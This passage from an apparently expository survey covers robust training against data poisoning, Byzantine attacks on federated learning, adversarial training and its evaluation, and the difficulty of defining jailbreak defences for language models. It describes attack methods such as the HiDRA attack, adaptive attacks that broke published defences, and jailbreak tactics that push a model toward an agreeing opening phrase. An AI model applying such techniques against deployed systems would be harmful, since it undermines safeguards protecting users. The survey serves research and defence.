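3. Pass these gradients through the randomised filter for means, which scores each example by how far out its gradient lies in the direction of greatest variance.
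4. If the filter deletes nothing, return the model. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the remaining examples.

The filter finds harmful outliers because training ends where the average gradient of the whole sample is about zero. If the inliers' gradients do not average to zero there, the outliers' gradients must cancel them. Suppose 1% of the sample are outliers (ε = 0.01) and the inliers' gradients average 1 in some direction. The outliers' gradients must then average −99, which adds about 0.01 × 99² = 98 to the variance in that direction. So if the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the inliers' average gradient cannot be much longer than σ√ε.

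The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns parameters at which the gradient of the true risk is at most of order σ√ε, plus any error left by the training software. This bound does not depend on the dimension. If the risk is convex, such parameters are close to optimal. For a neural network, they may only be a point where small changes bring little improvement, and the model could still be poor.

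The theorem assumes that the inliers' gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, for all permitted parameters at once. Their average must also be close to the true gradient. Linear regression meets these conditions if the inputs are not too heavy-tailed and the sample is large enough, and the error in its coefficients is then of order √ε. The guarantee for support vector machines and logistic regression is weaker, with excess loss of order ε^(1/4) up to logarithmic factors. When ε = 0.01, ε^(1/4) is about 0.32.

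Robust gradient descent runs a mean estimator at every step, whereas Sever runs its filter once per round of training. Diakonikolas and colleagues designed Sever this way because a pass of the filter takes more computation than a gradient step, and most passes during training delete nothing. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, Sever is much faster in practice.

### Experiments on drug data and spam

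The experiments with Sever used a simpler version of the algorithm, which deletes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a fixed number of rounds. The regression task was to predict protein activity from 410 features of possible drugs, with 3,084 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The attacker added outliers designed to make the model predict zero for everything. The spam task used a support vector machine to classify emails from the energy company Enron, with 4,137 training messages, 1,035 test messages and 5,116 features.

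The competing methods deleted examples with distant inputs, large losses or large gradients, or used RANSAC. The comparison also included training without a defence.

| Task and measure | ε | No outliers | Sever | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug data, mean squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Enron spam, test error | 1% | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43% to 20.48% |

On the regression tasks, most of the competing methods did worse than no defence. The outliers' scores lay well inside the normal range, so these methods mainly deleted good data.

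Sever performed worse on spam at ε = 3 percent, where its worst error was 13.53 percent. Its error stayed below about 7 percent for 42 of 48 attacks but was much higher for the other six. In those six, the model initially classified some outliers correctly, so their hinge loss and its gradient were zero and the filter missed them. After Sever deleted the other outliers and retrained, the model misclassified the missed ones and they received high scores, but the experiment allowed only two rounds. With a third round, the error was at most 7.4 percent for all six attacks.

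The researchers added the third round after seeing which attacks succeeded, and they did not then test outliers designed to survive three rounds. They also used uncorrupted data to tune the regularisation strength and the true ε to set the number of deletions, and a defender may have neither. Still, the results show that checking gradients for a shared direction catches outliers that checking their size misses.

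### The best possible rate for convex training

Sever's theorem leaves open how much data robust training needs. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, answered this for convex risks in the strong contamination model. Let D be the largest distance between two permitted parameter vectors. The best possible excess risk, meaning the amount by which the risk exceeds its minimum, is of order

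Dσ (√ε + √(d/n)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The √ε term is the price of corruption. The other term is the usual error of a finite sample, which falls to the level of the first once n is about d/ε.

Sever also achieves the √ε term, but its proof requires many more samples. Let L be the maximum distance between an example's gradient and the mean gradient. After correcting an error in the original analysis, Gao and colleagues put Sever's requirement at about dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴. With d = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and L = 10σ, that is 200 million samples instead of one million. If this distance has no upper limit, as with Gaussian data, L is infinite and the guarantee does not apply.

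Their algorithm returns to estimating the gradient robustly at every step, but computes each gradient at the nearest point of a fine grid of parameter values. The proof therefore requires the inliers to be well behaved only at the grid points, and a different set of inliers may be used at each one. Sever relies on a single set that is well behaved everywhere, because it deletes examples permanently. Robust gradient descent now has the better theoretical guarantee, while Sever is easier to add to existing software.

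### When most of the data are bad

All these methods assume that the inliers are a majority. Suppose instead that only a fraction α = 0.2 of the data is clean. The adversary can arrange the other 80 percent in four clusters that look exactly like clean samples with different means. The learner sees five equally plausible clusters and cannot tell which is genuine, however much data or computing time it has. Any rule that returns a single mean can therefore be arbitrarily far off.

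In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant therefore let the learner return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues had introduced earlier. In the example, a list of five means is enough. In general the list needs about 1/α entries. It does not need many more, because each plausible answer needs its own cluster with a fraction α of the data, and clusters that are far apart hardly overlap.

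According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the best possible error of the closest entry is of order √(log(1/α)) for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, and of order 1/√α if the analyst knows only that the variance is bounded. Both grow without limit as α falls, but the second grows much faster. At α = 0.01 they are about 2 and 10, omitting constant factors.

An ordinary filter fails here because the data don't determine which of two distant clusters it should delete. A multi-filter, introduced in 2018, can keep both. When the data vary too much along some direction, it either deletes points that are almost certainly outliers or divides the data into two overlapping subsets, at least one of which retains nearly all the inliers. It repeats this on each subset until the variance is small, then returns the subsets' means. The sum of the squared sizes of the subsets never rises, which limits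 their number.

A user still has to choose from the list. *Learning from Untrusted Data* also proposes "semi-verified" learning, which uses a small amount of trusted data to make this choice. The paper's algorithm for training models requires a lot of computation. Diakonikolas and colleagues object that it has to solve a large semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices, and that it performs much worse than ordinary training when there are no outliers.

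### Training with hostile machines

In federated learning, a server trains a model with many other machines, called clients, which do not share their data. Each client computes an update from its own data and sends it to the server as a vector with one number for each of the model's d parameters. The server averages the vectors and uses the result to update the model. A client can ruin the average by sending a false vector.

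Someone who poisons a central training set influences gradients only through the examples, but in federated learning a hostile client can send any vector. Federated learning therefore comes close to the strong contamination model, with clients in place of samples. Researchers call such clients Byzantine, a term for machines that may behave arbitrarily. The usual defence replaces the average of the clients' vectors with a robust mean.

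In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) divide these rules by how far hostile clients can move the result. For coordinate-wise medians, trimmed means and the geometric median, the limit is of order √(εd) times the largest standard deviation of the honest vectors. For filters and related methods, it is of order √ε times that standard deviation. The first limit is larger by a factor of order √d, and √d is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

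However, a filter has to find the direction of greatest variance. By one count, standard routines take on the order of d³ operations to do this for d parameters, or 10¹⁸ for a million. Practical systems therefore cut each vector into short chunks and filter each chunk separately. This saves computation but makes the error depend on dimension again. If a million parameters are divided into 1,000 chunks and the attacker can cause an error of √ε in each, the total error by Pythagoras' theorem is √1,000 × √ε, or about 32 times the error in one chunk.

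Their attack, HiDRA, exploits this weakness. The attacker controls a fraction ε of the vectors and knows the aggregation rule and the variance it permits. The researchers tested attackers who saw all the honest vectors and attackers who saw only their own vectors. With ε = 0.2, the trained model's accuracy fell from over 80 percent to below 10 percent in several cases. Earlier attacks had lowered it by less than 5 percent in the same setting. In low dimensions, where the filter needs no chunks, the attack moved the mean about as far as the theorem allows, which shows that the bound is tight.

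HiDRA is consistent with the theorem about filters, which covers only filters that examine whole vectors. Choudhary and colleagues also argue that the computational bottleneck is fundamental. They prove that, for some inputs, any fast rule with the stronger guarantee would give a fast way to approximate the direction of greatest variance.

The argument that this direction takes too much computation to find is less convincing. Diakonikolas and Kane report that one pass of a filter takes time roughly proportional to nd, and that newer algorithms compute the whole estimate in about that time. Choudhary and colleagues themselves mention approximate methods that take about n²d operations. With 100 clients and a million parameters, that is 10¹⁰ operations, which a modern computer can perform easily. So although the attack is strong evidence that filtering in chunks is unsafe, it does much less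 to show that defenders have to filter that way.

### What fast algorithms probably cannot do

Some gaps between theory and practice seem permanent. For Gaussian data in the strong contamination model, Tukey's median has an error of order ε but is impractical to compute, while the fast filter has an error of order ε√log(1/ε). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, gave strong evidence that no fast algorithm can close this gap.

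Their result concerns statistical query algorithms, which have no access to individual samples. Such an algorithm can only query the average of a function with values between −1 and 1, such as the share of the data with v·x above 3, and each answer is correct to within a tolerance τ. Answering one query from real data takes about 1/τ² samples. Despite this restriction, filters, gradient methods and nearly all other statistical algorithms with proven guarantees can be implemented with such queries.

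In the proof, the clean data come from a Gaussian whose mean is slightly displaced from zero along a hidden direction v. The adversary changes a fraction ε of the distribution so that, along v, the averages of x, x², x³ and so on up to the m-th power are the same as for a Gaussian centred at zero. In every direction perpendicular to v, the data are already standard Gaussian. A query gives almost no information about v unless it is aimed close to v, and a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. The algorithm must therefore make exponentially many queries or need extremely precise answers, which would take a number of samples that grows as d to a power proportional to m.

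The adversary can match more moments when the displacement is smaller, so greater accuracy requires more computation. Diakonikolas and colleagues also found an algorithm that reaches an error of order ε, with a running time close to their lower bound. As ε shrinks, both the running time and the bound outgrow any fixed power of d.

The gap for the mean is small, but other problems have much larger gaps, even against Huber's adversary. If the analyst knows that only k of the mean's d coordinates are nonzero, about k log d samples are enough in principle, but efficient statistical query algorithms need about k². Estimating the variance in every direction to within a fixed error takes about d samples in principle and about d² with an efficient algorithm. For d = 10,000, that is ten thousand samples compared with a hundred million. Without outliers, simple fast methods need only the smaller number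 of samples in both problems.

Known structure can make covariance matrices easier to estimate. Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, determined the best possible accuracy for many kinds of structure, such as sparsity, up to a factor of log(1/ε). Their estimator compares candidate matrices arranged in a large tree, and the theorem covers its accuracy but not its speed.

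A statistical query lower bound is proven, but it applies only to one class of algorithms. Diakonikolas and Kane also describe evidence of limits on fast algorithms that relies on an unproven conjecture about graphs. If the clean data have bounded fourth moments, an error of order ε^(3/4) is possible in principle, but the standard filter reaches only √ε. A natural way to improve on the filter is to check that the remaining sample also has bounded fourth moments. If the conjecture holds, no fast algorithm can do this check in general. The check is feasible for distributions whose moment bounds have a short algebraic proof of a particular form, and for these a fast algorithm reaches ε^(3/4).

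### Does it help the adversary to see the data?

Blanc and Valiant proved that, when data are plentiful, an adversary gains little extra power from seeing the sample before corrupting it. They convert any method that withstands an adversary who has not seen the sample into one that withstands an adversary who has, and the new method is fast if the original was.

In regression, however, an "oblivious" adversary is one whose outliers cannot depend on the inputs. This is much stricter than having to commit in advance, because an adversary can commit to a rule that treats different inputs differently. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with clean Gaussian inputs and corrupted responses y. The smallest achievable error in the coefficients depends heavily on what the adversary can do. The table omits constant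 factors, and σ is the standard deviation of the ordinary noise.

| Power over the responses | Best possible error |
|---|---|
| Corrupts a random fraction ε, without regard to the inputs | σ√(d/n) / (1 − ε) |
| Corrupts a random fraction ε, with values that depend on the inputs | σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)) |
| Also chooses which responses to corrupt | σ(√(d/n) + ε) |

The result in the middle row is new and overturns a lower bound from a 2020 paper. It shows that the error can shrink to zero even if ε stays fixed. With one input variable, the method uses only examples with large inputs and fits a line that minimises the sum of absolute errors. A corrupted response can tilt the line less when the input is large, because the same vertical shift is spread over a longer distance. Robust methods usually give extreme points less weight, but this one can rely on them because the analyst knows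 that the inputs are genuine.

The error falls very slowly with more samples. With ε = 0.1 and a million samples per dimension, the corruption term falls to about a third of σε. Halving that would take about 10¹⁸ samples per dimension. The method also has to search every direction when there are many input variables. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no efficient statistical query algorithm can improve on an error of order σε, and they obtain similar evidence for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data. In practice, therefore, knowing that the inputs are clean does not improve this rate.

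### When nobody knows how much is corrupt

Many robust methods require the user to supply ε, which is unknown when an adversary corrupts the data. Fast algorithms can estimate a Gaussian mean with the best possible error without knowing ε, but it is much harder to state how accurate the estimate is.

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, consider confidence sets, which are regions that contain the true mean with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If ε is known, a ball with a radius of order √(d/n) + ε is enough. If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 0.05, the smallest reliable set has a diameter of order

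1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

The confidence set stays large even if the data are perfectly clean, because the analyst can't tell that they are. Suppose a million one-dimensional observations look exactly like a standard Gaussian centred at 0. It could still be that 95 percent of them come from a Gaussian centred at 0.01 and the adversary chose the other 5 percent to make up the difference. The adversary can do this up to about 5 standard deviations to the right of the centre, and only about one observation in seven million lies further out. The confidence set must therefore include 0.01, although the usual standard error of the mean would be only 0.001.

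Computing the smallest reliable set is also impractical in high dimensions. A statistical query algorithm that achieves a diameter of 1/√m needs either exponentially many queries or a number of samples that grows as d to a power proportional to m. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm with similar requirements, which searches for weights that make the sample's first m moments match a Gaussian's. Halving the 1/√m part of the diameter means quadrupling m, which raises these requirements to roughly their fourth power.

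## From 2017: adversarial training as robust optimisation

Removing outliers from a training set does not stop evasion. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues proposed training networks directly against the altered inputs they might meet later. They looked for the parameters with the smallest robust risk:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

In robust optimisation terms, each input's uncertainty set is the ball of radius ρ around it. Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who from 1939 studied decisions that minimise the largest possible risk.

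The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed network, and the outer minimisation is training. Much of the earlier work fits this scheme. For example, the fast gradient sign method approximates the inner maximum in one step, and the robust counterpart gives the exact maximum for a linear classifier.

### The attack inside the training loop

Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent. (The name comes from descending the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.) The search starts from a random perturbation within the permitted radius and then repeats the update

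δ ← clip( δ + γ · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)) ),

where γ is a small step size and ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input. The clip operation is the projection. If a coordinate of δ has moved beyond ρ or −ρ, it returns the coordinate to that limit. For the photographs of CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ρ = 8/255, or eight steps of an 8-bit brightness scale, and trained against seven updates of size 2/255.

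This search is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, since a network's loss can have many local maxima inside the ball. To see how much this matters, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several test images. The maxima it reached were about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their losses were nearly equal, without outliers. From this, they conjectured that a network that withstands projected gradient descent will withstand any attack that uses only gradients. They conceded that there might be a few isolated perturbations with much higher losses that the search almost never finds.

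### Why the outer step is legitimate

Once the attack has found a perturbation δ*, training treats x + δ* as an ordinary example and takes a gradient step in θ. This step isn't obviously justified, because it holds δ* fixed even though the worst perturbation changes with θ.

Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring it. Let φ(θ) be the loss at the worst perturbation of one example. If the gradient of L with respect to θ varies continuously, and only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

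∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed.

For any parameters θ′, φ(θ′) is at least L(θ′, x + δ*, y), because φ is the maximum of L over all perturbations. The two are equal at θ. The gap between them is therefore smallest at θ, so its slope there is zero and the two functions have the same gradient at θ.

One training step on a linear model with two inputs illustrates the theorem. Let the weights be w = (0.5, 0.5), and take an example x = (1, 0.1) with label +1. The adversary may change each input by up to ρ = 0.2. Without an attack, the margin is 0.55 and the hinge loss is 0.45. The worst perturbation lowers both inputs by 0.2, to (0.8, −0.1), which cuts the margin to 0.35 and raises the loss to 0.65. With this perturbation held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is (−0.8, 0.1). A training step of size 0.5 changes the weights to (0.9, 0.45). The worst perturbation stays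 the same, and the loss under it falls to 0.325.

The exact formula for linear classifiers gives the same gradient. For positive weights, the worst-case loss here is

1 − (w₁ + 0.1w₂) + 0.2(w₁ + w₂) = 1 − 0.8w₁ + 0.1w₂,

which has slopes of −0.8 and 0.1. Training on the unaltered example would have raised both weights. Adversarial training lowers the second one because a perturbation of 0.2 can reverse the sign of an input of 0.1, so the adversary can turn that input against the model.

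Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Many of their units output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so the gradient jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that this is harmless because training almost never reaches a point exactly where the gradient jumps.

When several perturbations are tied for worst, a step against the gradient at one of them may not lower the worst-case loss, although Mądry and colleagues state that it does. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and two perturbations give losses of θ and −θ. The worst-case loss is |θ|, which is at its minimum when θ = 0. At that point, a step against the gradient at either perturbation moves θ away from 0 and so raises the worst-case loss.

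The most serious problem is that projected gradient descent finds a local maximum, while the theorem concerns the global one. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the training step helps against an adversary confined to that region. But the same step could raise the loss at a worse perturbation elsewhere in the ball. The theorem therefore makes adversarial training reasonable to try, but the evidence that it works on networks is experimental. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

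### The results of 2017

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared three ways of training the same wide network. The table gives its accuracy on the 10,000 test images. The attacks used ρ = 8/255.

| Training examples | No attack | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by projected gradient descent | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

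The network trained on one-step examples did better on images altered by the one-step attack than on clean ones. It had overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that this attack produces, and the multi-step attack defeated it completely. Earlier papers had often tested their defences against the one-step attack alone, so the high scores they report are weak evidence of robustness.

On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with ρ = 0.3, the adversarially trained network classified 98.8 percent of clean images correctly. Against the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, it classified 89.3 percent correctly. Its accuracy dropped sharply when ρ slightly exceeded the value used in training.

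MNIST is an unusually easy case because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so comparing them with a threshold removes small changes. Training left only three of the 32 filters in the network's first layer in use, and each of them applied such a threshold. Mądry and colleagues also built these features into a network by hand and trained it without adversarial examples, but projected gradient descent fooled that network on every test image.

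Robust training also needed larger networks. Very small networks that could learn to classify clean digits failed to learn under adversarial training and predicted the same digit for every image. Mądry and colleagues suggest that a decision boundary that must avoid a whole ball around each example has to be more complicated than one that only separates the examples.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

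Adversarial training gained trust partly because many rival defences failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading conference, and circumvented seven of them. Those seven had made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens. Some defences include an operation without a usable derivative, so the gradient is missing or wrong. Others randomise the network or its input, so the gradient changes from one evaluation to the next. Still others pass the input through a long chain of network evaluations, so the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control during backpropagation. Attacks that follow the gradient fail in all three cases,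 much as the plain attack of 2013 failed on networks with flat scores. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed an attack technique for each type.

Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which take account of how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, even though the designers of all thirteen had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have broken all of them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it. If an attack fails, the defence may be strong, but it is at least as likely that the attack was poorly suited to it.

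Adversarial training has held up much better. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack their models. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, their CIFAR-10 model still classifies 44.04 percent of attacked images correctly, less than two points below the 45.8 percent in the original test. Four other defences from 2019 and 2020 score between 0 and 1.35 percent there.

Adversarial training's record in tests does not prove robustness, since testing gives only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Certificates give lower limits but need different methods. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) calls it empirically robust, but notes this limitation and adds that it scales poorly to large models.

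### The cost of training and two kinds of overfitting

Each step of projected gradient descent needs another gradient computation for every training example. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

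Researchers therefore tried to make one-step attacks good enough for training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reviews these methods. One uses the same gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the model. Another starts the one-step attack from a random point, which exposes the network to more varied perturbations. On RobustBench, three well-known fast methods from 2019 and 2020 score between 41 and 44 percent, about the same as the original method, and two of them use a considerably smaller network.

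The main danger of these shortcuts is "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network's accuracy against projected gradient descent suddenly collapses partway through training, while its accuracy against the one-step attack remains high. Remedies include adjusting the step size, choosing better starting points and penalising networks whose gradients change quickly between nearby inputs.

You and Lee propose replacing the loss on the perturbed input with an upper bound. A network's final layer gives each class a score. The usual loss is a convex function of these scores, and You and Lee prove that its curvature is at most 1/2. If f(x) is the vector of scores, the loss at x + δ is therefore at most

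L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x))·∇L + ¼‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²,

where ∇L is here the gradient with respect to the scores at the clean input. Minimising this expression rewards correct answers on clean inputs and discourages the scores from moving when the input does. In experiments it made several fast methods more robust with little extra training time. The bound applies only to the perturbation that the one-step attack found, however, so a low value does not guarantee a low robust risk.

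The full method has a slower problem called robust overfitting. As training continues, the network keeps improving on adversarial versions of the training images, while its accuracy on attacked test images stagnates or falls. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, credit this finding to Leslie Rice and colleagues. Researchers have reduced the problem by averaging the parameters over training and by supplying more varied data.

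Theory offers only partial guidance on how much data adversarial training needs. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove that the best robust classifier for a sample approaches the best one for the whole distribution as the sample grows, and they bound the remaining error. They allow the classifier to be any rule, which makes the problem tractable but leaves out the restrictions and training difficulties of real networks.

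### Synthetic images and larger networks

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and most of the progress on it since 2020 has come from adding synthetic ones, made by image generators trained on the originals. On RobustBench, the best such entry from 2021 used 100 million synthetic images and scores 66.10 percent. Better generators produced more realistic images, and a 2023 entry reached 71.07 percent with 50 million.

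Bartoldson and colleagues studied systematically how robustness depends on the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images, using generators of seven quality levels. They then fitted formulas to the results. One of them was

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data the second. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Better images lower B and E.

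According to this formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate as each other when more computing power is available. The previous record holder had used too large a network and too little data. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large and scored 71.59 percent, about one percentage point above the old record. They then used more computation to train a larger network on 300 million synthetic images, and reached 73.71 percent.

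That 2024 model remains first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with ρ = 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first in June 2026. It classifies 93.68 percent of unaltered images correctly, 20 percentage points more than under attack. The best ordinary model reaches 99.50 percent on unaltered images, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

Computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap, since under the fitted formulas robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent even with perfect synthetic data and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and this one assumes that nobody improves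 the architecture or the training method. It is good evidence that only scaling up the 2024 approach is impractical, but weaker evidence of exactly where accuracy would level off.

### Images that fool people too

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100 percent, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. The people classified about 64 percent of these images correctly on average, and GPT-4 44 percent. If the people had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 percent.

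Some attacked images no longer matched their labels. One picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to participants. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, and in 39 percent of these the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong label. Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49 percent and the human estimate to 96.46 percent.

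A radius of 8/255 thus seems large enough to change the true label of about 7 percent of the test images, at least when the attack targets a robust network. To score perfectly on the benchmark, a network would then have to give these images their original labels, which are no longer correct. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues took the gap between people and machines as a sign that the two make decisions in fundamentally different ways. The gap is still large, but these results show that part of it comes from a flaw in the benchmark.

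The 90 percent figure for people is a rough estimate. All three participants worked on the project, and nobody tested them on the 7,371 images the network got right. The comparison also favours people, because the attack searched for changes that fool the network rather than a person. The agreement between 90.46 percent and the predicted ceiling may therefore be partly a coincidence.

### How far to trust the scores

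A robustness score depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a component that rescales the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.12 to 58.66 percent against 20 steps of projected gradient descent, but only from 44.28 to 47.28 percent against AutoAttack, a gain less than a third as large.

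AutoAttack is the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard. It combines four attacks, some using gradients and others only the model's outputs, and needs no tuning by the user. The paper that introduced the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, explains that the organisers exclude certain types of defence that AutoAttack handles badly. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, since designers might otherwise fit their defences to AutoAttack.

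One such attack changed the top of the leaderboard. *MeanSparse* (2024) proposes an operation, added after training, that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features around their averages. Its developers added it to the leading model of Bartoldson and colleagues, with the following results.

| Attack | Leading model | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 50 steps | 76.36% | 78.21% |
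| AutoAttack | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| Strongest known attack | 73.71% | 73.10% |

The strongest attack substitutes a usable approximation for the gradient of MeanSparse's added operation. Against this attack, the model does slightly worse with the operation than without it. Bunzel's benchmark uses only the AutoAttack figures, so it still ranks the MeanSparse version as the most robust model.

Corrections of this size are rare for plain adversarially trained networks. Their scores drop by at most 0.13 points where RobustBench lists a stronger attack than AutoAttack. The large drops occur in defences with special components. Both MeanSparse entries near the top of the leaderboard lost two to three points, a network based on differential equations lost seven, and one that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent. An adaptive attack reduced another network with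 this last defence to 0.16 percent.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared AutoAttack with a large pool of other attacks on 30 defended models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each model and each of 1,000 test images, they recorded the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation that any attack in the pool had found. They used these sizes to plot a curve of each model's accuracy at every radius, then measured how close AutoAttack came to this curve. A score of 100 percent means that an attack matches the pool's best result at all radii.

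AutoAttack scored between 98.3 and 99.9 percent on every model for ℓ∞ perturbations, and its lowest score for ℓ2 perturbations was 93.7 percent. These percentages compare areas under curves and do not translate directly into points of accuracy. They are also relative to the pool of attacks, which may lack one that works better on a particular defence. Still, the result suggests AutoAttack's ℓ∞ scores for ordinary adversarially trained models are close to the best that current attacks can do.

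The ranking of models is less reliable than their scores. When Scionis and colleagues changed the radius, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2 attacks, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞ attacks. A model that leads at ρ = 8/255 therefore may not be the best choice against an attacker who uses a slightly larger or smaller radius.

### Language models have no agreed perturbation set

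The same min-max problem is hard even to write down for language models. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr (2025) argue that problems of this kind have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers turned from image classifiers to language models. Carlini and Tramèr had helped to break many of the defences described above.

Stating the problem requires a set of permitted perturbations. For images, a ball around the original makes sense because the correct answer depends on the input, so replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. But much research on language models concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. Developers want a model not to produce such text for any input, so there is no original input to stay close to. Attackers can use role play, long conversations or strings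 of nonsense. Many studies even let them retrain the model. This would be pointless with an image classifier, because an attacker who could retrain it could simply make it inaccurate.

Researchers also need a loss to maximise, which is harder to choose for harmful text than for misclassified images because "harmful" has no formal definition. Some attacks maximise the probability that the model's answer begins with a phrase agreeing to the request, which is a rough proxy for harm.

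Even with a defined set of allowed attacks and a loss, projected gradient descent does not carry over from images to text. Pixel brightness can change by tiny amounts, but text consists of separate words and symbols with nothing in between, so a gradient may point in a direction where no text exists. Rando and colleagues report that automatic searches over text are little more efficient than random search, and that human experts still find better attacks. For image classifiers, automatic searches found better attacks than experts did. This weakens adversarial training in particular, because a developer can only train on attacks that the inner search finds.

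Developers use adversarial training on language models anyway, in two modified forms. One trains the model on attacks that have already succeeded, which gives no assurance about new ones. The other perturbs the numbers inside the model instead of the text. These numbers vary continuously, so gradient methods work again, but it is hard to tell from a radius in that space which texts an attacker could write. Other defences add a separate classifier to detect attacks or harmful answers, or randomly alter the input before the model processes it. According to Rando and colleagues, none of these approaches allows a formal analysis of security, and the first tests of some of them overestimated their robustness.

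Measuring success is also difficult. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. These judges are less reliable than people and may be open to attack, and many count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss everything the judge misses. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by this measure, so a test must also check that the model remains useful, and language models have too many uses for one accuracy figure to cover. Companies offer many leading models only through their own services and may change them without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment on the same model.

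Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. They note that researchers have not solved even the "toy" problem of small image perturbations, where everyone agrees on the rules. That problem at least gave researchers a common test that a bad defence could clearly fail, and they have found no comparable minimum requirement for language models.

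## From 2018: proofs that a prediction cannot be changed

An attack on a network can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is too weak. A certificate removes this doubt by proving that no perturbation within a given radius can change the prediction. Around 2018, researchers found two main ways to certify deep networks. One computes limits on the network's possible outputs, and the other takes a vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

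### Bounds from below and from above

For a deep network, researchers usually can't compute the worst loss within radius ρ, but they can bracket it:

loss under an attack ≤ worst loss ≤ certified bound.

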